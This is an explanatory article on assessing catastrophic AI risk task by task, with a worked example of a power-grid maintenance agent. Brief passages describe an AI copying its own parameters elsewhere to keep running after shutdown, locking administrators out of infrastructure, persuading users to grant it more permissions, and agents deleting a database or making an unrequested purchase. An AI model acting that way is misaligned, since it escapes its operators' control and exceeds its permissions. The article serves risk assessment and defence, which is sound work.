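# Assessing Catastrophic AI Risk Task by Task

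## Risk, catastrophe and what counts as a task

Task-by-task assessment is a way of judging whether artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe. An assessor lists the pieces of work that people give to AI systems, asks what harm could follow from each, and combines the answers. The approach has no founding text or standard procedure. People who use it borrow from safety engineering, AI safety research, labour statistics and law. Labour statistics already describe jobs as lists of tasks, and the European Union's AI Act attaches duties to particular uses of AI.

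The usual alternative to assessing risk task by task is to test the trained AI itself and ask how dangerous its abilities are. The two approaches can give quite different results, because the same AI may do one job harmlessly and put many lives at risk in another. Comparing them requires definitions of risk, catastrophe and task. None of these words has a settled meaning, so an assessor can change the result just by changing a definition.

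### Risk

Safety engineers define "risk" as a combination of how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. This definition comes from ISO/IEC Guide 51, which underlies many international product-safety standards, and the AI Act repeats it almost word for word. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) presents it alongside an older definition by Kaplan and Garrick (1981), who described risk as a triplet of a scenario, its likelihood and its consequences. The scenario is worth keeping because it often begins with a task, so we can trace a disaster back to a particular piece of work, which we can't do with a probability alone.

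*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) defines a hazard as a condition that can result in harm, and a risk as a hazard with a probability and a severity attached. In its example, a language model produces text that encodes bias for or against some groups of people. The bias is the hazard, and it becomes a risk only when someone rates how severe the result could be and how likely it is. The paper rates the severity as "critical" because incitement or discrimination may injure several people.

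The simplest way to combine the two numbers is to multiply them and add up over everything that might happen:

$$\text{Expected risk} = \sum_{E} P(E) \times s(E)$$

where $P(E)$ is the probability of an event and $s(E)$ the severity of its harm. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, give the case of a 30 percent chance of losing 1,000 and a 70 percent chance of losing nothing, which makes an expected loss of 300. The trouble starts with rare disasters. One chance in a million of a million deaths comes to one expected death, and so does the certainty of a single death, yet few governments would treat the two alike. Gasiola and colleagues call this the blind spot of expected risk. They read the AI Act as "severity-first": ask how bad the harm could be, and weigh its probability only afterwards. The order matters, since a regulator who filters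 by probability first will end up with a different set of systems. For catastrophes the severity-first order also saves effort, because probability is usually the harder number to get.

Estimating probability is harder still because the assessor must first define the event. The chance that one conversation with an AI system does serious harm may be tiny, while the chance that some conversation does so in the course of a year is much larger. In an invented example, if each conversation had a one-in-a-billion chance of doing serious harm and people held a billion of them in a year, the chance of at least one such harm would be about 63 percent. An assessor of tasks therefore has to choose between rating a single execution of the task and rating a year of it at full scale. The method of estimation also matters for events that have never happened. Someone who relies purely on observed frequencies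 would give such an event a probability of zero, while someone who starts from a prior estimate would not. Gasiola and colleagues point out that when companies do their own assessments, a provider that collects little data will observe few harms and can report little or no risk. They call such manoeuvres "risk hacking" and suggest asking for estimates under several interpretations of probability.

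A variant of the definition takes likelihood and severity apart differently. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, use the formula

$$\text{Risk} = \text{Hazard} \times \text{Exposure} \times \text{Vulnerability}$$

In the formula risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability, hazard is how severe and how common the source of danger is, exposure is how much people or property come into contact with it, and vulnerability is how easily it damages them. The multiplication sign only means that the factors interact. A chemical plant can reduce the risk of a leak by using milder chemicals (less hazard), being located far from any town (less exposure) or giving its workers protective clothing (less vulnerability). Hendrycks and Mazeika also divide by the ability to cope with an accident or recover from it. If people lost control of a very capable AI system, their ability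 to cope might be zero, and the calculated risk would then have no upper limit.

This version suits assessing tasks fairly well, because exposure, vulnerability and the ability to cope depend mostly on the setting and hardly on the AI. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025) uses the same factors for legal risks, with "response" as the fourth. Companies have their own variants. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a provider that multiplies likelihood, severity and "observability" into a score from 1 to 64, so a lasting, sudden and unpredictable harm scores far above a brief, gradual one that is easy to detect. Such scores can rank hazards, but a hazard that scores 64 is not necessarily twice as bad as one that scores 32.

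### How much harm makes a catastrophe

*Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) uses "catastrophic risk" loosely for the chance of very large and far-reaching harm, such as the deaths of several million people or a severe disruption of social and political order across the world. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) gives nearly the same definition. Both treat existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects, as a subset. Existential risk needs separate reasoning because nobody gets a second attempt. Hendrycks and Mazeika measure reliability in "nines", $k = -\log_{10}(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of success. A 90 percent chance of success is one nine, and 99.99 percent is four. For most products, some number of nines is good enough. For an existential risk, they argue,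 every further nine remains valuable, since on a simple model it makes the catastrophe ten times less probable and the expected life of civilisation ten times longer.

Lawmakers have set a threshold far lower than three million deaths. California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53, 2025) defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model (one of the most capable general models) will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The harm must arise from a single incident (Mayer Brown, 2025). An earlier version of the bill, analysed in committee by the California State Assembly, set the threshold at 100 people.

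The casualty threshold determines which tasks are worth assessing. A threshold of 50 covers many ordinary tasks, from railway signalling to setting drug doses for a chain of hospitals. Very few tasks could cause several million casualties alone, so at that threshold most of the danger would have to come from tasks that spread, repeat or combine. However, the phrase "single incident" excludes harm that kills a few people at a time in thousands of places, however large the total. Used without qualification here, "catastrophe" has the researchers' larger sense.

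### Model, system, deployed task, society

People who say they have assessed "an AI" may have looked at any of four things. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 896 academic papers and more than 80 policy documents and found that even the two most basic terms, "model" and "system", lack a clear boundary. It proposes that a model consists of trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and an architecture, and that a system is the model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs.

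Courts and regulators have already had to distinguish between a model and the system built around it. In the Chinese AlienChat case, a court convicted an application's developers of producing obscene material. It placed the fault with the system because components built around the model had elicited the output. Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT in 2023 over the personal data used to train its underlying model. The service returned after OpenAI added disclosures, but a remedy applied to the system does not necessarily change the model, and Sun and colleagues observe that the data may have remained embedded in it.

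Assessors examine a model's capability (what it can do when made to try) and its propensity (what it tends to do when left to choose). Most published risk estimates for AI are of this kind. Touzet and colleagues object that capabilities are sources of risk, not risks themselves. They argue that a capability score is one input to a risk calculation, along with who might attack, what they would attack and how the harm would unfold.

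An assessment of a system covers the software and tools around the model as well as the model itself, but it can still leave out the setting where people use the system. *CENTRY* (2026), for example, divides a system's risk among its datasets, hardware and models. It has no separate term for deployment context, human oversight or external tools unless the assessor adds one. The paper describes this restriction as a deliberate first approximation.

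A deployed task is a piece of work given to a system in use, together with the setting, tools and authority the system gets for it. The task's affordances and permissions matter especially for risk. Affordances are the channels through which a system can affect the world, such as internet access. Permissions are authorisations to take a given kind of action, such as making a payment. Both can change within hours without any change to the model.

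Risk can also be assessed at the level of society, by asking how well institutions can cope with AI systems as a whole rather than with any single system. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) does this with a Delphi study, a structured way of pooling expert judgement. In it, 272 experts rated how vulnerable 7 kinds of actor and 14 sectors of the economy are to 24 risks.

Two other classifications of AI risk have no separate level for the task. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) sorts risks into capability, human interaction and systemic impact, while Hendrycks and Mazeika sort them into those of the AI system, the organisation that operates it and society. The middle level in each comes closest, as it concerns the people who use the system or the organisation that runs it, but two tasks in the same organisation can differ enormously in what is at stake.

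Suppose three customers use the same model. One has it summarise the news, another has it schedule repairs on a power grid, and the third uses it for AI research.

| Use | Hazard | Exposure | Vulnerability and ability to cope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising news | A false or missing statement | Readers of the summary | Readers can open the article; a correction takes minutes |
| Scheduling work on a power grid | Lines or plants out of service at the wrong time | Everyone whom the grid supplies | Hospitals and water pumps need power; restoring it may take days |
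| AI research | An undetected flaw in a new model, or in the test meant to find flaws | Everyone who later uses that model | The flaw may stay hidden until after release, and later models may inherit it |

A test of the model alone would give all three customers the same result. The differences in the table come from the work and its surroundings. The grid is an obvious concern, since *Dark Speculation* (2025) names the manipulation or coordinated failure of power generation and grids as one of four illustrative classes of AI catastrophe. But a system that drafts a schedule for an engineer to approve poses far less risk than one with permission to switch lines off. News summaries would also create much greater exposure if half a country read them during a military crisis. The direct harms of AI research are small, and the concern is over what it leads to. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for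 AI R&D* (2026) reports that many experts expect full automation of such research to massively speed up AI progress, and any harm would then come from the systems that followed.

### What counts as a task

Four definitions are in use, and they come from people with quite different purposes.

Labour economists define tasks as "what people do at work" (*Assessing employment and labour issues implicated by using AI*, 2025) and treat an occupation as a bundle of tasks. Their standard source is O\*NET, a database that describes about 1,000 jobs in the United States economy. Its current *Task Statements* file has 18,796 entries, each tied to exactly one occupation. A task counts as "core" if it scores at least 67 percent for relevance to the occupation and at least 3.0 on average for importance, and as "supplemental" otherwise.

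O\*NET's ready-made list of tasks is very useful to an assessor because the people who compiled it had no stake in the assessment's result and it is broad enough for large-scale work. *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026), for example, used a language model to generate 8,356 risk scenarios for 2,078 job tasks. But O\*NET covers paid occupations, so it leaves out building a pathogen for terrorism and work that only machines do. Its ratings can also mislead. A task rated below 67 percent for relevance is classed as supplemental regardless of its importance, so an emergency procedure that few workers ever carry out might well be classed as supplemental even if a mistake in it would kill many people.

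Some writers on AI safety define a task more abstractly, as a change from a starting state of the world to one of a set of desired end states. It comes from work that Kovarik introduced in *AI Services as a Research Paradigm*, a post with an accompanying document on how to study AI as a set of services. The definition covers any work, paid or criminal, human or mechanical. A reader of the post objected that this is too broad, since "become supreme ruler of the world" is a change of state and even random twitching can count as completing a task. A reply in the same discussion gave the example of building a house that its owner will like. One builder might ask routine questions, pick a standard design and follow the manual, while another might pursue the owner's approval by whatever means worked. Both builders start from the same state and reach the same end state, but by different methods.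 The definition leaves out the method, which may account for a large part of the risk.

Eric Drexler developed the narrower idea of a bounded service in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report from the Future of Humanity Institute, then a research centre at Oxford. According to the summary on the LessWrong forum's *AI Services (CAIS)* page, an AI service delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time. This definition excludes ruling the world, a goal with no natural end, but it limits the service without defining "task". Limits on time and resources also don't limit the consequences. For example, designing a dangerous virus has a definite result and might take a fixed budget and a few months.

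Finally, for people who test AI, a task is often a benchmark item, which is a fixed problem in a set environment with a rule for scoring the answer. Everyone can agree on whether the system succeeded, but the item leaves out much of the setting of real work. Epoch AI contrasts tuning a small language model, which makes a convenient test, with coordinating five projects at once across a million lines of code with no clear criterion of success. A benchmark item also usually carries no real authority and exposes nobody to harm, so a score on it is evidence about capability, even when the item has the same name as a dangerous job.

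"Become supreme ruler of the world" is a useful test of these ways of defining a task. O\*NET has no such occupation, Drexler's definition excludes it because it has no bounds, and no benchmark could score it fairly. Only the state-change definition counts it as a task. That is a defect for an economist, but for someone who assesses catastrophic risk, excluding it may be a worse one. People do give AI systems open-ended tasks, such as "grow this business", that leave the means and often the end point to the system. A definition that rejects such instructions as badly formed leaves out some of the work that most needs assessing.

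The other hard case is deciding how large a task is, since a job has no fixed number of tasks. O\*NET lists 15 for computer and information research scientists, but one of them, "Analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", covers nearly everything they do. Epoch AI's own list for AI research has more than sixty. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) divides work further, into "atomistic" tasks, and splits writing prompts for an AI system into seven steps, from defining the desired output to sharing the result.

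The number of tasks a job is divided into can change the estimate of its risk. Suppose an assessor never puts the chance of serious harm from any task below one in a thousand, and treats the tasks as independent. Her minimum estimate for the whole job is about 0.5 percent if she divides it into five tasks, and about 39 percent if she divides it into five hundred. Finer division raises the estimate in this case, but it can also let a company avoid a rule that applies only to tasks above some level of risk, because the company can keep dividing the job until no task reaches that level.

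Epoch AI's rule for how finely to divide work is to split a task if its parts would plausibly be automated at very different times, which suits a forecast of automation. A rule for assessing risk would have to be based on harm, and might be to split a task if its parts could hurt different people or need different tools and authority. On the power grid, drafting the repair schedule and ordering a line out of service would then be separate tasks, while looking up a date and typing it in would stay together. Applying such a rule would still take judgement, so two careful assessors could draw up different lists.

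The notion of a deployed task avoids some of these difficulties because it starts from an assignment. Random twitching does not count, since nobody asks for it. Ruling the world counts if somebody actually tells an AI agent (a system that takes actions over many steps with little human direction) to do it, and the assessor must then also describe the agent's tools and permissions.

### Four routes from a task to a catastrophe

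Going through work item by item and asking what could go wrong is a practice that comes from safety engineering. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers list the ways each component or function of a machine might fail and trace the effects of each failure. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team goes through a process step by step and asks what would happen if there were too much, too little or none of something. Fault trees start with an accident and trace it back to the combinations of events that could produce it. Koessler and Schuett list early attempts to apply all three methods to AI. Engineers have long known the limits of these methods. Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that complex, tightly coupled systems will have accidents caused by interactions between their parts, an argument Williams and Yampolskiy (2021) recount in *Understanding and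 Avoiding AI Failures*. Hendrycks and Mazeika warn that searching for one root cause misses feedback loops and indirect pressures. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a later method, therefore examines how the controls on a whole system might not have their intended effect.

FMEA is designed to find failures, but failure is only one of four ways in which a task given to AI could end in catastrophe. This is a working distinction that no standard sets out.

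- **The system fails at the task.** A system that schedules repairs on a power grid takes a second main line out of service while the first is still down, in a very cold week, and a region loses power.
- **The system succeeds at a harmful task.** A user asks how to make a virus spread more easily, and the system gives correct instructions.
- **The system does the task and causes side effects.** An operator tells a system to run the grid at the lowest cost. The resulting plan meets every stated requirement and leaves no spare capacity, because nobody listed spare capacity as a requirement.
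- **The system departs from the task.** A system that should be running experiments copies its own parameters to an outside computer and keeps running there after its operators end the project. If they can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop it, they have lost control.

The distinction matters in practice because making one route to catastrophe less likely can make another more likely. Better performance reduces the chance of failure at the grid, but it also makes the instructions for the virus more accurate. Williams and Yampolskiy make the related point that an autonomous weapon, which is built to kill, is far more dangerous in an accident than a machine that does harm only when it malfunctions.

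The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, which do not match the four routes one to one. Malicious use corresponds to success at a harmful task, but only when the user means harm, and a well-meaning user can also ask for something harmful. Malfunctions include both reliability problems and loss of control. An assessor of tasks would want to separate these, since a more reliable system does not necessarily stay within its task. Systemic risks, such as effects on the labour market, fit none of the four routes when no single task produces them.

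Records of past incidents give some idea of how common each route has been, though only for small harms. Williams and Yampolskiy reviewed the 92 incidents then in a public database of AI failures and found some degree of malicious intent in 8. They attributed the intent in two of those to the AI itself: a video game AI that exploited a bug to overpower human players, and Wikipedia bots that kept undoing one another's edits. The rest of the 92 were mostly accidents. These counts are weak evidence about catastrophes, because a person who sets out to kill millions needs to succeed only once.

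The routes are not sharply separated, and how an assessor classifies a case depends on how the task is worded. If the instruction is "reduce the number of alarms in the control room" and the system switches off the sensors, one assessor may record a side effect, while another may record a failure because the operator plainly wanted fewer faults. If the instruction were "repair the faults behind these alarms", switching off the sensors would look more like a departure from the task. Open-ended tasks are harder to classify. If an owner tells a system to make a company profitable and says nothing about means, an assessor has very little to measure a departure against.

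## How an assessment by task is carried out

*Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* is the published work that comes closest to a full assessment by task. It used a small language model, OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini, to write up to five risk scenarios for each job task. The model also rated each scenario's severity on a four-level scale, from minimal to critical, and noted whether the harm would come from replacing the worker or assisting them.

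The result is a long list of tasks with about four possible consequences each, but the labels don't include likelihood. The scenarios also concern job tasks in general, so they can't reflect one employer's tools and rules. The researchers allowed at most five consequences per task, partly to avoid highly speculative cases. That makes sense for everyday harm at work, but such a cap will tend to remove the rare and extreme cases that an assessor of catastrophes is looking for.

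*AURA* (2025) uses a smaller unit, the single action. It scores each pairing of an action and a context along several dimensions, so sending an email can score low in one office and high in another. Someone still has to choose the weights that combine the scores. Developers who follow *Safety Cases* (2024) start with unacceptable outcomes rather than tasks, then work back to the parts of a deployment that could cause them. The *PRA for AI Framework*, which adapts probabilistic risk assessment, starts with a taxonomy of hazards.

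Two publications set out steps an organisation could follow to assess a single deployment. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), by Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, deals only with loss of control. Heidy Khlaaf's *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, which the security company Trail of Bits first published in March 2023, covers hazards of every kind. The two fit together quite well, as an invented example can show.

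Suppose an electricity operator supplies three million people and wants an AI agent to schedule maintenance on its high-voltage lines. The agent would have five tasks: rank equipment by how badly it needs repair, propose dates for taking lines out of service, check those dates against expected demand, book crews and parts, and draft notices to hospitals and other large customers. The operator and its figures below are illustrative.

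### Writing down what the system is for

Khlaaf starts by defining the limits of a system's use. She borrows the concept of an operational design domain from automated driving, where it means a written statement of the conditions in which a system should work properly. A car that can safely drive itself on a highway in clear weather may not be safe on city streets or in a storm, and the statement has to make this clear.

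Khlaaf wants such a statement because general AI models usually come without one. People can use a general model in so many ways, each with its own risks, that she calls evaluating its safety "intractable". Aviation authorities, by comparison, certify a particular aircraft design against specific requirements, and no standard assessment exists for a generic vehicle. Khlaaf therefore wants a separate risk assessment for each intended use.

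Khlaaf's version of the operational design domain has five categories: the field of application, the people involved, the "vector" (the part of the system through which harm could enter or spread), legally protected characteristics such as age and disability, and the assets at stake. She wants assessors to consider every category, even one that doesn't look like a source of risk, and ask what hazards could arise from their combination. For example, age and disability matter to the electricity operator because some elderly and disabled people depend on electrical medical equipment at home, and a two-hour outage could kill one of them.

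The statement for the maintenance agent might read: "The agent plans work at least seven days ahead, on lines the operator owns, in ordinary weather and with a working feed of demand forecasts. In a storm or a declared emergency, the agent stops and human planners take over."

Khlaaf also separates what a system should achieve from what it must not do on the way. In her example, an automated car has to get into the right lane for a turn. The safety requirement is that it must not cross a lane boundary if doing so would force another road user to brake, accelerate or corner harder than a set amount. This requirement is necessary because a system can cause harm while doing exactly what its designers intended. The maintenance agent's goal might be to schedule every repair due this quarter, and its safety requirement might forbid taking a line out of service when only one other line supplies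 the same area.

A written limit, though, works only if staff follow it or somebody builds it into the software. A carmaker can block the automated mode in heavy rain, but an agent built on a language model takes instructions in ordinary words, so staff can ask it for help in a storm as easily as on a calm day.

Tight limits also make an agent less useful. Conventional risk management requires an organisation to assess every new activity before deployment and to list its full scope. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), this does not work for agents with a broad remit, and organisations usually respond by narrowing what the agent may do until it fits an ordinary assessment. They then lose most uses other than narrow, procedural ones. The maintenance agent passes because its job was already fairly procedural, but an agent told to "keep the grid in good condition"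 would not.

### Deciding whether the context is high-stakes

Stix and colleagues would prefer to start from the AI's capabilities and propensities, but they argue that nobody can yet do this reliably for loss of control. Experts disagree about which abilities an AI system would need to escape control, what smaller abilities make those up, and how much of each would be dangerous. There is also no accepted way to account for abilities that are harmless alone but dangerous together. So the Playbook covers deployment context, affordances and permissions, which a deployer can see and change today.

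A deployment context has two parts, the environment and the use. An AI system that transliterates old documents in a military archive and one that helps select targets are both in a military environment, but only the targeting system is in a high-stakes context. Stix and colleagues describe such a context as one where a malfunction could reasonably be expected to have severe effects, and where features such as great complexity or little time to respond make the malfunction more likely to spread before anyone can stop it. They don't claim that malfunctions are more frequent there.

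The proposed first list of high-stakes environments consists of critical national infrastructure, the military and AI research. The evidence for this list is thin. A review of 130 works found 12 loss-of-control scenarios concrete enough to compare, of which two were set in critical infrastructure and two in the military. AI research is on the list mainly because AI companies and researchers give it so much attention. In effect, the list reflects which disasters people have imagined in detail, so it could easily omit a setting that nobody has written a scenario about.

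Official lists of critical sectors differ, so they don't settle which contexts are high-stakes. The EU's cybersecurity directive counts banking, public administration and space among its highly critical sectors. The American list leaves out some of the EU's sectors and includes dams and the defence industry. Stix and colleagues leave open which measures should decide whether a context is high-stakes.

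The method rules out deployment for a few uses, whatever the benefits and safeguards. The only example given is direct control of nuclear weapons, where loss of control would have "critical and absolute consequences", and there is no test for identifying other such uses. For everything else, the deployer weighs the remaining risks against the benefits, so the decision rests with the party that stands to gain from deployment.

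In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio and colleagues name three factors that affect the risk of losing control, all very similar to the Playbook's. Criticality is the importance of the systems or processes that the AI interacts with, such as energy grids. Access is what the Playbook calls affordances, and "permissions" means the same in both documents. This agreement is weaker support than it seems because Charlotte Stix, the Playbook's lead author, also belongs to the report's writing group.

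The two differ most in how they describe the setting. In the report, criticality is a matter of degree and depends on how important the surrounding systems are, so any agent that works closely with a power grid would probably rate highly. The Playbook's test also considers the AI's use and the time available to respond, and it gives a yes-or-no result. The Playbook is a set of instructions, while the report makes no policy recommendations and treats the three factors together as one condition for loss of control, alongside sufficient capability and a harmful propensity.

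Careful assessors could reasonably disagree about whether the maintenance agent's context is high-stakes under the Playbook's test. A badly timed outage could have severe effects, which satisfies one half of the test, but people have plenty of time to catch a mistake as long as the agent only proposes dates a week or more ahead. The Playbook's checklist includes a question about whether any particular affordance or permission would make the context high-stakes, so the assessor may have to revisit the judgment after deciding what the agent can do.

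### Tracing how a failure would spread

Whether or not the context is high-stakes, the next step is to look for failures that could spread from one system to another. Following the checklist, the assessor assumes that something has gone wrong, whether from misalignment (the AI system's goals differ from what people intended) or from a malfunction. The assessor therefore doesn't have to estimate the chance of misalignment, which nobody knows how to do well, but this step can't distinguish a likely disaster from a very unlikely one.

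At the electricity operator, the assessor might suppose that the agent has scheduled repairs in the same week on two lines that back each other up. If nobody notices and a third line fails in a storm, part of the region loses power. Water pumps stop, and mobile phone masts run down their batteries. The repair crews then become hard to reach, so an outage that should have lasted hours lasts days. None of these later failures involves AI, and an assessor who looked only at the agent's software would miss them.

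Assessors also have to trace backwards to the agent's inputs. The agent relies on demand forecasts, which may come from another AI system. If that system underestimates demand in cold weather, the agent will choose bad dates even if it does its own job correctly. Stix and colleagues recommend threat modelling (working out in advance how harm could come about) and red teaming (deliberately trying to make a system fail).

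They also sort outcomes by severity and by how hard they would be to stop. A "deviation" causes limited harm and is easy to contain, as when an AI coding tool deleted a database, or when an OpenAI agent bought something after its user had asked it only to find the cheapest option. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage that people can eventually contain, perhaps with great difficulty and expense. "Strict" loss of control is permanent, as in human extinction. Eight of their 12 concrete scenarios were bounded. In one of those, an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, hospitals and ports slow drastically, and people have to pull systems offline to recover.

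The assessor measures severity by economic cost, so the ranking depends on the dollar value assigned to a life. For an engineered pandemic, Stix and colleagues valued each life at $50,000, which puts the cost of two billion deaths at $100 trillion. A large blackout caused by the maintenance agent would probably count as bounded, because the operator could restore power with enough crews and time.

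### Limiting what the agent can reach and do

Affordances and permissions are easy to confuse. In the Playbook's example, an AI system may have technical access to a social media site, which lets it read posts, but lack permission to publish any. It may also have permission to publish but no connection to the site, in which case it can't publish until someone connects it.

The deployer checks whether the task needs each affordance and each permission, and withholds any that it doesn't. For each one the task does need, the deployer works out every action it would make possible, then narrows it as far as the task allows. Security engineers call this the principle of least privilege. For permissions, the deployer must also consider how much human oversight each one removes. For example, an agent with permission to run any code can do so without its user knowing.

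Stix and colleagues use the example of an agent that manages an email inbox. The proposal gives it access to email, a calendar, the internet and the user's files, with permission to read, send and delete messages and to download attachments. They drop internet access, because the agent can answer emails without it, and permission to delete, because archiving keeps the inbox tidy and the user can undo it. Then they narrow the remaining access. The agent can attach files from one folder only, or must get the user's approval before it sends anything. It can see when the user is busy but not with whom. It can download only less risky types of file, or none.

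The same reasoning gives the maintenance agent the following limits.

| Task | Affordance | Permission | Main hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank equipment by need of repair | Inspection records | Read | The agent ranks a failing part too low |
| Propose dates for outages | Outage schedule | Read; an engineer enters approved dates | Two lines that back each other up are out together |
| Check dates against demand | Demand and weather forecasts | Read | The agent treats a very cold week as mild |
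| Book crews and parts | Booking tool | Write, up to a spending limit | Crews are far away when a line fails |
| Draft notices to customers | Text editor | Draft; staff send the notices | A hospital gets no warning |

The agent gets no internet access, no email account and no connection to the control room switches. Email would be convenient for the notices, but it would also let outsiders send the agent instructions disguised as ordinary messages. The Playbook's inbox example excludes such attacks, so an assessor has to add them. Even the read permissions carry some risk, because a saboteur who can question the agent about the outage schedule can find out in which weeks the grid will be weakest.

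The hard part is deciding what is "strictly necessary", which Stix and colleagues list as an open question for high-stakes uses. The answer often depends on how the task is worded. "Order parts from the approved supplier" requires a connection to one company, whereas "find the cheapest parts" seems to require access to the whole internet.

These limits may also not last. Stix and colleagues expect financial incentives and strategic rivalry to push organisations to grant AI systems more permissions. They also think a sufficiently advanced system might persuade poorly informed users to give it extra permissions, or find a way around the limits. Bengio and colleagues also note that deployers may face pressure to cut back on safeguards that are slow or costly to develop. The electricity operator would be wise to send every request for a new permission to someone whose own work the permission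 would not speed up.

### Adding likelihood and severity

The Playbook gives no probabilities, but Khlaaf provides a format for them, adapted from an American military safety standard. Every hazard gets a severity from 1 (catastrophic) to 4 (minor) and a frequency from A (frequent) to E (improbable). Together these make a code, such as 1C, that shows which hazards to deal with first.

Two features of this format make catastrophes hard to assess. The top severity level already includes a single death, so a hazard that could kill one electrician and a hazard that could kill a million people both score 1. An assessor would have to add levels above that one. Khlaaf also leaves estimating likelihood outside the scope of her paper. Engineers can measure how often a hardware component fails at random, but software fails because of flaws in its design, and in machine learning the design determines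 only how a model learns, not what it learns. For the same reason, she rejects component-by-component methods such as FMEA for measuring the safety of AI models.

The assessor must therefore find the likelihoods elsewhere. For the maintenance agent, some could come from running it on past years' data and counting its mistakes, and others from the operator's records of line failures. Suppose the results for the hazard of a badly timed outage are these:

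- The agent proposes 1,000 outages a year, and 1 in 500 is dangerous.
- The engineer who reviews the proposals misses 1 dangerous outage in 50.
- Control-room staff, who look over the schedule before switching a line off, miss 1 in 10 of those that reach them.
- When a dangerous outage does go ahead, the chance that another line fails and causes a blackout is 1 in 20.

If these steps are independent of one another, the expected number of blackouts per year is

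$$1000 \times \frac{1}{500} \times \frac{1}{50} \times \frac{1}{10} \times \frac{1}{20} = 0.0002$$

or about one in 5,000 years. Assume that such a blackout leaves half a million people without power for two winter days and kills 20 of them. The expected loss is then 0.004 deaths a year. Most operators would probably accept that, given that human planners make mistakes too.

### Changing one permission from reading to writing

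After a successful first year, a manager decides that copying approved dates into the outage schedule wastes an engineer's time. The agent gets permission to write to the schedule directly. Nobody retrains or replaces the model, and it still proposes a dangerous outage once in 500 attempts.

Removing the engineer's review raises the expected number of blackouts to 0.01 a year, or one in a century. That is 50 times the earlier figure, because the engineer caught 49 out of 50 dangerous proposals. Testing the model before and after this change would show no difference.

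Khlaaf's method requires the team to propose safeguards, recalculate the risk and repeat until no unacceptable risk remains. One safeguard would be to give the job back to the engineer. Another would be a simple non-AI program that rejects any outage that would leave an area dependent on a single line. If the program stopped 19 out of 20 dangerous entries, the agent could keep its new permission at a much lower risk.

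| | Read only, engineer enters dates | Write to schedule | Write, with automatic check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous entries that reach the control room, per year | 0.04 | 2 | 0.1 |
| Expected blackouts per year | 0.0002 | 0.01 | 0.0005 |
| Average interval | 5,000 years | 100 years | 2,000 years |
| Expected deaths per year | 0.004 | 0.2 | 0.01 |

*All figures are illustrative.*

The change is much less visible in Khlaaf's format, where a fifty-fold increase in risk may change the rating by only one letter. She defines "occasional" (C) as a probability between one in a thousand and one in ten. If this range is applied to yearly probabilities, the hazard is rated 1C with write permission. With read permission, its probability falls below the range, so it is rated 1D or lower.

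The result depends heavily on how carefully the engineer checks proposals. Bengio and colleagues describe a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did a labelling task with suggestions from an AI system. Participants were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when correcting them took extra effort, or when they had a favourable view of AI. Labelling is very different from grid planning, but an engineer who has approved hundreds of good proposals in a row may well become less careful too. If the engineer missed one dangerous outage in five, the read-only arrangement would lead to a blackout every 500 years on average, and granting write permission would multiply the risk by only five. The new permission would look almost harmless, but only because the engineer's poor checking had already made the read-only arrangement unsafe.

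Write permission can also make the worst case worse, which the table doesn't show. An engineer who enters dates one at a time is likely to notice if 30 lines are due to go out in the same week. An agent with write permission could misread a single forecast and enter all 30 in a few seconds. Control-room staff who check each entry separately might find nothing wrong with any of them, and the resulting blackout could cover the whole region. The multiplication above would not apply, because it treats every proposal as a separate event. With less time to catch a mistake, the context also changes from borderline to high-stakes under the Playbook's test.

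Even a regional blackout would fall far short of a catastrophe unless the same fault struck many operators at once, and no operator can assess that risk alone.

### Who draws up the task list, and when to redo it

These calculations cover only the tasks on the list, so leaving a task off has the same effect on the total as rating it perfectly safe. Nobody identifies the hazards of an omitted task or assigns safeguards to it. Choosing who writes the list is therefore probably the most important judgement in the procedure, and the published methods give little guidance on it.

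Khlaaf recommends dividing the work among people with backgrounds in policy, safety, security, engineering and law. The Playbook leaves decisions about acceptable risk to the deployer. *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* takes its tasks from an existing database. *AURA* has a mode in which the agent assesses its own actions as it works. Human operators can inspect and override the results. Self-assessment is fast, but a flaw that leads an agent to choose a dangerous action might also lead it to give that action a low risk score.

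At the electricity operator, anyone who might draw up the task list would leave something out. The company that sells the agent knows its functions but has never seen the control room. The manager knows the official procedure and has an interest in a favourable result. The planners know how people really work, including the shortcuts, but may be reluctant to write those down. Suppose control-room staff have started to ask the agent during storms which repairs they can safely postpone. This sixth task is outside the written limits, arises when there is least time to respond, and is known only to the staff. Comparing the list with the agent's logs every few months would reveal it. Having two groups draw up lists separately would also help, because any task that appears on only one list should be checked again.

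The team also has to decide when the list is out of date. Stix and colleagues want the checklist repeated at regular intervals and whenever the risk changes, for example because a more capable model replaces the old one or an inbox starts to receive more confidential messages. For the maintenance agent, the obvious reasons to reassess are a new model, a new tool, a wider territory or a changed permission. Slow changes are harder to notice. If the engineer's average review falls from ten minutes to twenty seconds over a year, no single day's change looks large enough to prompt a new assessment.

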